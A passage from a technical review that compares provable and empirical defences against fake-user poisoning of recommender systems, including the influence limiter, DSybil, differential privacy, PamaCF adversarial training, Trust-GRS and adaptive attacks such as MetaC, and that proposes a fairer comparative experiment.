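| 6 | 0.249 | 0.206 | honest | 0.413 |
| 8 | 0.628 | 0.437 | honest | 0.874 |
| 9 | 0.874 | 0.500 | false | 0.124 |
| 10 | 0.124 | 0.112 | false | 0.000 |

The honest ratings reduced the error by 0.864 in total, and the false ones raised it by 0.874. The net damage of 0.01 equals the starting credit.

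The target user would still notice a completely wrong prediction for the ninth item, and an attacker who wants to promote a single product might be willing to submit eight honest ratings to do it. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that they limit net damage and don't try to prevent damage on any single item. They also count only the immediate change in a prediction. A fake rating can also distort the algorithm's predictions for later items. They leave that effect to future work, although an attacker who knows the algorithm could easily plan for it.

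Genuine raters have to earn their influence in the same way, so the system ignores part of what they know. The loss per rater grows only with the logarithm of *e*/*c*. In the example, protecting against a million fake accounts instead of a hundred would raise the number of useful ratings a new rater needs for full influence from eight to 21. Resnick and Sami proved that no method with this kind of guarantee can do fundamentally better in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to tell an informed rater from a lucky guesser. A recommender with such a guarantee against an unlimited number of fake accounts would therefore have to ignore every rater, which would make it useless.

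### A limit on bad recommendations

The logarithm also appears in *DSybil* by Yu, Shi and colleagues (2009), a method for sites such as Digg, where people vote for news stories they find interesting. For a given user, a story is either good or bad, and other people can vote for it but not against it. DSybil gives every voter a trust score, which starts at zero and is separate for each user who receives recommendations. If the combined trust of a story's voters reaches a threshold, DSybil can recommend that story. If no story reaches it, DSybil picks one at random. The user then reports whether the story was good, and the scores change as follows:

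- If a good story was below the threshold, its voters without any trust share a fixed amount, equal to half the threshold. Then the trust of all its voters doubles.
- If a good story was above the threshold, nothing changes.
- If the story was bad, its voters lose half their trust.

Voters earn no trust for backing good stories above the threshold, so attackers gain nothing by voting for stories that the user would have received anyway. The drawback is that genuine voters gain nothing from these votes either.

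These rules limit the damage because attackers lose trust when they do harm. When a bad story is above the threshold, its voters lose trust equal to at least half the threshold. Attackers can gain trust only from good stories below the threshold, and they gain at most one and a half times the threshold per story, which is enough to push at most three bad stories above it. There can't be many of these good stories, because each one also doubles the trust of genuine voters who share the user's taste. Once these voters have enough trust, the stories they vote for are above the threshold.

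Yu and colleagues assume that at least a fraction *p* of the available stories are good and that a small group of *D* like-minded genuine voters has voted for a fraction *f* of the good ones. If no story gets more than *M* fake votes or *W* genuine ones, the expected number of bad stories that the user reads is at most

$$\frac{1+2p}{pf}\;D\,\bigl\lceil \log_2\bigl(4(W+M)\bigr)\bigr\rceil .$$

For example, suppose half the stories are good, three like-minded voters cover 60% of the good ones, and each story has up to 1,000 genuine votes. The bound is then 380 bad stories with 100,000 fake votes per story, and 720 with ten billion. Someone who reads 20 stories a day reads 7,300 in a year, so the larger bound is about one in ten of the stories they read that year.

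Yu and colleagues tested the method on a year of data from Digg, with an average of 1,239 genuine voters and up to ten billion fake ones per story. About 12% of the recommendations were bad. The share dropped to 6% for a user who had started a day before the attack and to 4% for one who had started a month before. To make ten billion votes hard to cast, they suggest requiring each voting account to solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week. An attacker would then need about a million hijacked computers.

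This doesn't contradict Resnick and Sami's impossibility result. An attacker can create any number of accounts over time, but the bound still depends on the number of fake votes per story. It also requires like-minded voters who seldom vote for a bad story, and users with unusual tastes may have none. Yu and colleagues say that DSybil isn't suited to Netflix or Amazon, where people expect recommendations on a finer scale than good or bad.

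### Distortion that fades as a user rates more

Van Roy and Yan (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, need no record of each rater's past usefulness. Their theorem covers what they call linear algorithms, which learn a probability distribution over complete sets of ratings. If a share *r* of the profiles in the training data is fake, a linear algorithm learns the mixture

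$$P_{\text{all}}=(1-r)\,P_{\text{honest}}+r\,P_{\text{fake}} .$$

It predicts a user's next rating by conditioning this mixture on the ratings the user has already given. Suppose 10% of the profiles are fake, and each of a user's ratings has a probability of 80% under the honest distribution and 50% under the fake one. The weight of the fake distribution then falls from 10% to about 1% after five ratings and 0.1% after ten.

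The theorem measures distortion by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Averaged over a user's first *k* ratings, the distortion is at most

$$\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

The bound holds because any sequence of ratings is at least (1 − *r*) times as probable under the mixture as under the honest distribution, so the divergence over the whole sequence is at most ln(1/(1 − *r*)). This total is the sum of the divergences at each step, so dividing it by *k* gives the average. The argument holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and every honest rating.

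If users only like or dislike items, the average drop in the probability of a correct prediction is at most the square root of half this bound. With 10% fake profiles and 22 ratings, this limit is less than five percentage points. With 20 ratings and 1% fake profiles, the usual share in attack experiments, it is 1.6 points. With 1% fake users, PORE's default settings can't guarantee even one item on MovieLens-1M.

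The bound is an average, so the user could still notice a wrong recommendation. With 10% fake profiles, the theorem would allow all the distortion to fall on one product, whose predicted rating could then shift by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit doesn't shrink as the user rates more products. Van Roy and Yan say they can't give guarantees for individual products. The calculation also assumes that users rate products as the algorithm would predict from honest data, and real people may not.

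Nearest-neighbour algorithms, which predict from similar users or similar items, have no such protection. Van Roy and Yan construct an example in which every honest profile has a matching fake profile that copies its ratings and adds false ones for the remaining products. However many ratings a user gives, the fake profiles stay among the nearest neighbours, and the root-mean-square distortion stays at 0.24. With the same share of fakes, the bound for a linear algorithm is below 0.24 from the seventh rating on. Item-based recommendation, a base algorithm for both PORE and bi-smoothing, is also a nearest-neighbour method.

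Van Roy and Yan also tested three algorithms on 500 films from Netflix, training on 4,000 genuine users and adding 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake ones who promoted half of the films. A linear algorithm and a naive Bayes algorithm, which behaves like a linear one when there is enough data, stayed below the theoretical bound, but the nearest-neighbour algorithm far exceeded it. For users with many ratings, naive Bayes was the most accurate of the three even without an attack, but none matched Netflix's own system.

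### Differential privacy as a defence

A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of exp(ε). It does this by adding random noise, and a smaller ε requires more noise. Privacy researchers use it to hide whether a particular person's data was in the training set, but it also limits what a fake user can do. Each fake user multiplies the limit by exp(ε), so *e* fake users can change any probability by at most a factor of exp(*e*ε). The table applies this to ten fake users.

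| ε | Largest factor for ten fake users | Film with a 90% chance of being in the list | Film with a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | keeps at least 73% | reaches at most 0.27% |
| 1 | 22,026 | keeps at least 0.004% | no useful limit |

The 73% comes from the film's 10% chance of being left out, which can rise to at most 27%.

With ε = 0.1, the guarantee is attractive because it works against promotion, where PORE's certificate is weakest, but with ε = 1 it is practically worthless. Against sixty fake users, even ε = 0.1 lets probabilities change by a factor of up to 403, and the platform would need an ε of about 0.017 to reduce that factor to 2.7. The guarantee also applies to probabilities before training, so a film with a 73% chance of being recommended can still be missing from the list a user gets.

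The definition must treat a user's entire row of ratings as one person's data. If the algorithm protects only single ratings, ten accounts with 100 ratings each count as 1,000 changes, and at ε = 0.1 the factor is exp(100). The guarantee must also exclude the ratings of the user who receives the list, because otherwise those ratings could hardly affect the recommendations, which would then not be personal. Many private algorithms also allow a small probability δ that the limit fails. At ε = 1, ten fake users multiply δ by about 12,800.

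*Data Poisoning Attacks against Differentially Private Recommender Systems* (Wadhwa, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) uses simulations of common fake-user attacks to compare ordinary matrix factorisation, which learns a vector for each user and item, with a private version. Such experiments can show whether the noise added for privacy helps against known attacks, even when ε is too large for a useful guarantee.

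### A guarantee that fake reports can turn against users

Some recent recommenders use a "Not Interested" button to limit how much unwanted content people see. The system estimates how likely each user is to reject each item and removes items above a risk threshold. It sets this threshold using a group of users held back for calibration, so that the expected share of unwanted items stays below a target α. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens if some of these calibration users coordinate their reports.

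Their theorem gives an upper bound on the expected share of unwanted items for genuine users. If *K* of *Q* calibration users are attackers who flag everything they are shown, the bound is

$$\max\Bigl\{0,\ \alpha-\frac{K}{Q+1}\Bigr\}.$$

With 4,000 calibration users, 40 attackers and a target of 2%, the bound falls to 1%. The attack strengthens the formal guarantee only because it makes the system filter more aggressively than the target requires. The system replaces the removed items with ones the user has already seen. In simulations with data from the video app Kuaishou, attackers who made up 1% of users lowered nDCG by up to 20%. Under the strongest attack, up to 80% of the recommended videos were repeats.

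Attackers could also do the opposite and never report anything. If a tenth of the calibration users did this, an average of 2% unwanted items across all of them would mean 2.2% among the genuine users. The more general form of the theorem would still give a bound of 2%, but it assumes that the calibration data are exchangeable with new users' data, which is false when some accounts behave differently from genuine users.

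As a remedy, De Toni and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each user, calibrated only on that user's own reports. In their simulations, this raised nDCG by about 0.3 under the strongest attack and removed almost all the extra repeats. But their theorem bounds only unwanted content, and they don't prove any minimum level of recommendation quality, so their results aren't comparable to PORE's guarantee. They also kept the ranking model fixed throughout, so fake accounts could still poison it during retraining. The separate thresholds need a lot of data too, since by their formula a target of 2% requires at least 49 calibration interactions from each user, even if the user rejects nothing.

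### Whether PORE was first

Resnick and Sami proved in 2007 that a fixed number of fake accounts can't do more than a fixed amount of damage. About 16 years later, Jia and colleagues called PORE the first framework for building provably robust recommender systems, which is wrong if taken literally. DSybil and the theorem on linear algorithms had also appeared by then, both in 2009. Van Roy and Yan mention an even older result, by O'Mahony and colleagues in 2004. It bounds the error of a nearest-neighbour algorithm on one product when every user rates every product and the attackers behave like honest users on all other products. Later work in this tradition also went beyond recommendation. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol that helps honest members of a community decide whom to deal with.

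The claim is much more defensible if it refers to recommendation lists. None of these older theorems guarantees how many chosen items stay in a particular user's top-N list, and there seems to be no earlier proof that does. Van Roy and Yan considered measuring how an attack changes the quality of the top-ranked products but decided against it, partly because such a measure is hard to analyse. Their bound can't replace that measure, because even small changes in predicted ratings can reorder a list. If two films have predicted ratings of 0.80 and 0.81, a shift of 0.02 is enough to swap them, and in a long catalogue many films are that close together.

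PORE also works with any base algorithm and doesn't need feedback on earlier recommendations, whereas the influence limiter and DSybil need a user who keeps reporting what was good. That feedback is the main reason their guarantees weaken only with the logarithm of the number of fake accounts or votes. Without it, PORE can't give less weight to a base recommender whose past recommendations were wrong.

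## Comparison with robust training that has no proof

Adversarial training takes two or three times as much computing as ordinary training and often improves recommendations even when nobody attacks, but it doesn't guarantee robustness. Certifying MovieLens-100k at PORE's default settings takes as much computing as about 21,200 full trainings.

### Training against a harmful shift

Xiangnan He and colleagues introduced the method for recommenders in 2018 as Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR). It builds on models such as BPR. If Θ stands for all the user and item vectors and $\mathcal{L}$ for the ordinary loss, Zhang and colleagues write the objective as

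$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta+\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\arg\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\Theta+\Delta).$$

Here Δ is the most harmful shift of the vectors, ε is its largest permitted length and λ is the weight of the second term. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train the model in the ordinary way for a number of epochs (passes through the data).
2. Take a batch of BPR's triples (a user, a chosen item and another item).
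3. For each triple, find the direction in which moving the three vectors raises the loss fastest, and move each vector by ε in that direction.
4. Compute the loss with the shifted vectors, multiply it by λ and add the ordinary loss.
5. Return to the original vectors, update them to reduce this total, and continue with the next batch.

Suppose a user has the vector (2, 0), the chosen item (1.5, 1) and the other item (0.5, 1). The scores are 3 and 1, so the chosen item leads by 2 and the loss is 0.13. With ε = 0.1, the most harmful shift moves the vectors to (1.9, 0), (1.4, 1) and (0.6, 1), and the lead shrinks to 1.52. With ε = 0.5, the lead disappears and the loss rises to 0.69. Ordinary training would barely change these vectors, but with λ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the second term pushes the two scores apart about four times as strongly as the first.

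Wider leads should make attacks by fake users harder. But ε doesn't correspond to any number of accounts, and its effect depends on the length of the model's vectors. If all the vectors in the example were twice as long, the lead would be 8, and a shift of 0.5 would still leave a lead of 3.5.

### A different shift for each user

APR uses the same shift size ε for every user. *Improving the Shortest Plank* notes that a single size can worsen recommendations for users whom the attack wouldn't have affected, or fail to protect those it does affect. Zhang and colleagues varied the shift for five users in Gowalla, a data set of check-ins at places, and found that each user's recommendations improved up to a certain size and then got much worse. This size differed from user to user.

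Their method, PamaCF, therefore sets the size for each user by the length of the user's vector **u**:

$$\rho\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\lVert \mathbf{u}\rVert-\text{average length}}{\text{average length}}\right).$$

The designer chooses ρ, and the average is over all users. With ρ = 0.9, the shift is 0.45 for a user vector of average length, 0.66 for one twice as long and 0.34 for one half as long. Short vectors still move further relative to their length, but the difference is smaller than with a single ε.

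### What the theorems bound

Zhang and colleagues justify these sizes with four theorems about a much simpler system with only one item. Each user either likes the item (*r* = 1) or dislikes it (*r* = −1). A user's vector starts at $r\bar{u}$, where $\bar{u}$ is a fixed vector, plus random noise of size ω in every dimension. The item's vector starts as the average of the users' vectors, each multiplied by that user's *r*. The system predicts "like" if the inner product of the user's and item's vectors is positive, and the recommendation error is the probability that this prediction is wrong.

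The first theorem is that, after some ordinary training, one more epoch of adversarial training leaves a lower error than one more ordinary epoch. The second extends this result to the case where an attacker has added fake users, provided that no entry of their vectors exceeds a fixed size. The system has only one item, so fake users have nothing else to rate, and the attacker inserts their vectors directly. The other two theorems give upper and lower bounds on how much the error falls from one adversarial epoch to the next, with and without fake users. These bounds rise with ε, which is the argument for giving each user the largest shift they can tolerate.

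All four theorems require $\bar{u}$ to be much longer than ω and

$$\epsilon<\frac{\min(\lVert \mathbf{u}\rVert,\lVert\bar{u}\rVert)}{\eta\lambda},$$

where η is the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

None of these results is a certificate, because the first two theorems only compare two ways of training and set no limit on the damage. They would hold even if adversarial training lowered the error only from 80% to 79.9%, in which case the attacker could still ruin most recommendations. The theorems also describe the average over random starting vectors for one item, whereas a certificate has to cover a particular user's list in the system the platform runs.

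The lower bound on the improvement is also tiny. With 101 users and $\bar{u}$ three times as long as ω, the reduction in error guaranteed by the bound for clean data is less than $10^{-197}$, because under these assumptions the system makes practically no mistakes to begin with.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the simplified system is a limitation. The only finding they apply to real recommenders is that users with longer vectors tolerate larger shifts. The exact limit would be little help in choosing ρ. With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, the highest learning rate they tried, the limit is ten times the length of the user's vector, but ρ worked best between 0.7 and 0.9.

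### Results against four attacks

The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Zhang and colleagues added fake users equal to 1% of the genuine ones to Gowalla (29,858 users), Yelp2018 (31,668 users) and MIND (141,920 news readers). The fake users promoted five unpopular items that had been in nobody's top 50. Zhang and colleagues used four attacks. Random and Bandwagon combine the target items with random and popular items respectively, while DP and Rev optimise the fake profiles.

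The table shows the percentage of users who had a target item in their top 50 with a matrix factorisation model, averaged over the five targets and five runs.

| Data set | Defence | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | none | 0.148 | 0.120 | 0.201 | 0.246 |
| Gowalla | APR | 0.201 | 0.184 | 0.034 | 0.261 |
| Gowalla | PamaCF | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.079 |
| Yelp2018 | none | 0.035 | 0.073 | 0.223 | 0.153 |
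| Yelp2018 | APR | 0.012 | 0.057 | 0.185 | 0.098 |
| Yelp2018 | PamaCF | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.135 | 0.045 |

In the strongest attack on Gowalla, about 300 fake accounts got the average target item in front of about 73 people. PamaCF reduced this to about 24. Averaged over all attacks and data sets, the success rate was about half that of the best competing defence. (Zhang and colleagues give the reduction as 44.92% in one place and 49.92% in another, and the entries in their table average 48.9%.)

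They conclude that adversarial training is a stable defence against various attacks, but their results for APR don't support this. On Gowalla, three of the four attacks did better against APR than against no defence. The results varied so much between runs that this may be chance, but they don't show that APR helped. A platform that had adopted APR because of the Yelp2018 results could have been wrong to expect the same protection on its own data.

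The choice of model can matter as much as the defence. LightGCN, which works on the graph of users and items, was far more exposed to the Rev attack on Gowalla than plain matrix factorisation. With LightGCN, the average target reached 0.718% of users without a defence and 0.336% with PamaCF, which is still more than with undefended matrix factorisation.

Without an attack, PamaCF raised recall at 20 on Gowalla from 11.35% to 13.48%. APR alone reached 13.06%, so most of the gain came from adversarial training itself rather than from PamaCF's personalized perturbation sizes. In image classification, by contrast, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data.

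Some of the reported gains look too large, however. The undefended LightGCN had an NDCG at 20 of 8.27 on clean data, but 10.10 under the DP attack and 10.25 under Rev. Fake users shouldn't improve a ranking by more than a fifth, so the clean model was probably not as well trained. PamaCF's NDCG is 24% higher than the clean model's, but only about 1% higher than LightGCN's under those two attacks.

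Recall with PamaCF stayed between 13.35% and 13.61% under all four attacks. This is weak evidence of robustness, since the attackers only wanted to promote five items and recall for the undefended model hardly fell either. Zhang and colleagues didn't test attacks meant to make recommendations worse in general, the kind PORE's certificate covers.

### Giving suspicious data less weight

Other defences try to recognise fake users during training and reduce their influence. *Trust-GRS* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) protects recommenders that use graph neural networks. These networks update each user's vector from the vectors of the items the user interacted with, and each item's vector from those of its users, so the effects of fake interactions can spread through the graph.

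Trust-GRS identifies likely fake users by how quickly the model learns them. In nine attacks that Mu and colleagues examined, the training loss fell faster for fake users than for genuine ones, perhaps because the fake profiles resemble each other. After five epochs, the method takes the 0.5% of users with the lowest loss, who in one test were all fake. It looks for the items that these users share and gives each item a probability of being a target. It then averages these probabilities over the items in a user's history to get the probability that the user is fake. The second stage of training gives likely fakes little or no weight.

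Simply deleting the users with the lowest loss reduced accuracy by as much as 41% and did not keep the target items out of people's recommendation lists. Working back from the suspicious users to their shared targets catches fakes whose own loss looked normal.

Mu and colleagues tested twelve promotion attacks on three data sets, with fake users equal to 5% of the users. Without a defence, target items appeared in the top 50 for between 0.04% and 0.29% of users on MovieLens-1M with LightGCN. The figure was as high as 9.5% with some other graph models. Trust-GRS reduced it to zero in every case.

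These zeros depend on the threshold above which the method treats an item as a certain target. With a threshold of 0.8, three of the strongest attacks still got through on MovieLens-1M. With 0.6 they didn't, but lowering the threshold further reduced the recommender's accuracy by up to 31%. Mu and colleagues could see which threshold worked because they knew the targets, but a platform doesn't know them, so it can't check whether its own threshold is low enough.

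An attacker who knows the method could also try to use it against a competitor. On MovieLens-1M, the 0.5% of users with the lowest loss are only about 30 accounts. If the attacker registered that many near-identical accounts and had them all interact with a rival's product, Trust-GRS might treat the product as a promotion target and suppress it. Mu and colleagues don't test this, but they suggest, as future work, making fake users' training behaviour more like that of genuine users, which would weaken the distinction the method relies on.

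Other methods reduce the weight of individual interactions in the graph. *On the vulnerability of graph learning based collaborative filter* (2023) scores how suspicious each interaction is and weakens the most suspicious ones. In its experiments, the attack moved items from tenth to second place on average, and the defence cut the shift in rankings to between 14% and 22% of its undefended size. The paper also gives a theoretical guarantee of robustness, so a defence of this type doesn't have to be purely empirical.

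Edge reweighting applies a similar idea to recommenders that predict from similar users. It estimates how sensitive each link between two users is to small adversarial changes, and gives sensitive links less weight. This doesn't require labelled fake users, but a sensitive link can also be genuine, for example between two people who share an unusual taste.

### When the attacker knows the defence

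None of the four attacks on PamaCF had access to the defended model, and all are older than PamaCF. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022) show what a better-informed attacker can do to GraphRfi, a recommender that estimates each user's probability of being genuine and multiplies the user's part of the training loss by it. GraphRfi's defence is to detect fake users during training, so the result doesn't carry over directly to adversarial training.

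Their attack, MetaC, assumes the attacker knows the data and the algorithm. It begins with every fake user connected to every item and assigns a probability to each possible rating. The attacker trains a copy of the recommender for a few steps, calculates how each probability affects the ranking of the target items, adjusts the probabilities and repeats. Finally, each fake user keeps only the few ratings with the highest probabilities. Lai and colleagues report that MetaC promoted target items effectively even with small budgets.

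GraphRfi failed because it learns from labels that say which users are fake, and in practice some fake users escape detection and are labelled "normal". At first GraphRfi rated these accounts as suspicious, but as training continued it learned to reproduce their labels, and by the end it rated them almost as trustworthy as genuine users. Lai and colleagues' own defence treats the labels as uncertain and revises them during training. They say it works even if the platform has correctly identified only 30% of the fake users.

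The same approach would work for testing adversarial training. The attacker would replace the ordinary loss in the copied recommender with the adversarial one, so each training step would take two or three times as much computation. PamaCF might withstand this attack well, but Zhang and colleagues' experiments can't show whether it would, because none of their attacks was designed to find fake ratings that still work after adversarial training.

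### The defences side by side

The table compares the two certified methods with PamaCF and Trust-GRS. The accuracy figures for the certified methods come from the MovieLens-100k comparison published with node-aware bi-smoothing. A dash means that the researchers who proposed the method did not report that measurement for recommendation.

| | PORE | Node-aware bi-smoothing | PamaCF | Trust-GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
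| Attacker | knows everything, gives any number of ratings | knows everything, gives at most 10 ratings per account | four existing attacks without access to the model | twelve existing attacks |
| Data set | MovieLens-100k | MovieLens-100k | Gowalla | MovieLens-1M |
| Fake users | 10 (1.1%) | 10 (1.1%) | about 300 (1%) | about 300 (5%) |
| Accuracy without attack | precision 0.203 | precision 0.209 | recall 0.135 | almost unchanged by the defence |
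| Measured accuracy under attack | – | – | recall 0.134 to 0.136 | up to 31% lower at strict thresholds |
| Guaranteed accuracy under attack | precision 0.015 | precision 0.018 | none | none |
| Promotion attacks | no guarantee | no guarantee | strongest attack cut from 0.246% to 0.079% of users | cut to 0 |
| Training cost | about 21,200 full trainings at default settings | 100,000 trainings on thinned data | two or three full trainings | roughly one full training |

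The accuracy rows don't show that PamaCF is more robust than PORE. A measured result is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and a guaranteed result is a lower limit. With ten fake users, PORE's worst-case precision is between 7% and 100% of its value without an attack. With 1% fake users on Gowalla, PamaCF's worst-case recall is between 0% and 99% of its value without an attack. These ranges overlap almost completely, so either method could be the more robust one. The two results also come from different data sets and use different measures.

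To prove that PORE is better, an attack would have to push the robustly trained model below PORE's guarantee. On MovieLens-100k, the attack would have to remove more than 90% of the hits with ten fake accounts, or more than 70% with three. No attack described so far comes close. Attacks can therefore show that a robustly trained model is weaker than its authors believed, but they will seldom show that the certified model is stronger.

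Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial training needs no knowledge of the attack and improves recommendations anyway, which would give a platform reason to use it even if it had no fake users. Jia and colleagues argue that new attacks keep defeating such defences, and that only a proof can end this. Both arguments are sound but incomplete. Against ten fake accounts, the proof guarantees an average of only 0.15 hits in a list of ten, and few platforms would train a model thousands of times for that. Proponents of adversarial training have yet to show that their results hold against an attacker who prepares for the defence.

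### The missing experiment

A fairer comparison would run the same adaptive attacks on a certified ensemble and a robustly trained model, using the same data. MovieLens-100k is the obvious choice because PORE still gives a nonzero guarantee there against up to ten fake users, and the training requires a manageable amount of compute. BPR should be the base algorithm for both, since item-based recommendation has no learned vectors for robust training to perturb.

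The experiment should compare at least five systems: a single BPR model, the same model with APR, the same model with PamaCF, a PORE ensemble of BPR models, and an ordinary ensemble in which every BPR model trains on all the users. Averaging over many models may by itself make recommendations more stable. Without the ordinary ensemble, that stability could be mistaken for an effect of PORE's user sampling.

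Each system should face two sets of attacks, each run with one, three, five and ten fake users. In the first, the fake users would try to remove as many test items as possible from people's recommendation lists, which is the damage that PORE's certificate limits. In the second, they would promote an unpopular film, as in the tests of PamaCF and Trust-GRS.

The attacks have to be adaptive for every system. For APR and PamaCF, the attacker would copy the adversarial training. For PORE, the attacker would train a small ensemble on random samples that include the fake users, and adjust the fake ratings to change as many votes as possible. Vote counts don't change smoothly with the ratings, so the attacker could use predicted scores instead, as MetaC does for top-N lists. With 100 base recommenders, each round of adjustments would take about as much compute as 21 full trainings, so 100 rounds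 would take about a tenth of the compute needed for the certificate.

It isn't obvious that PORE would do better than a single model. With ten fake users, a sample of 200 users contains two fakes on average, the same 1% as in the whole matrix. Most base recommenders would face an attack of about the same relative strength as a single model does, and if the attack succeeds against most of them, the vote won't help. With one fake user, 79% of the samples contain no fake, so the ensemble should have a clear advantage.

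The certified accuracy would also serve as a check on the code and the proof. If an attack within the budget pushed the ensemble's precision clearly below the certified value, at least one of them would have to contain an error.

Attacking every combination of settings would take a lot of computing. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) explores a first step that takes less. It uses measures from epidemiology to rank a multi-agent recommender's configurations by how badly an attack is likely to affect them. If something similar worked for ensembles, researchers could attack only the settings that look most promising.

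A sixth system would combine the two approaches. PORE accepts any base algorithm, so a platform could train every base recommender with PamaCF and keep the certificate. Each base recommender learns from a sample of only 200 users, and adversarial training raised recall on all three of Zhang and colleagues' data sets. If it also meant that more of the base recommenders recommended the right films, the guarantee would get stronger. Training the ensemble would take two or three times as much computation.

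The platform would have to choose ρ and λ before any fake users could join, or separately within each sample. If it tuned them on everyone's ratings, fake users could influence all the base recommenders through these settings, and the proof would no longer apply.
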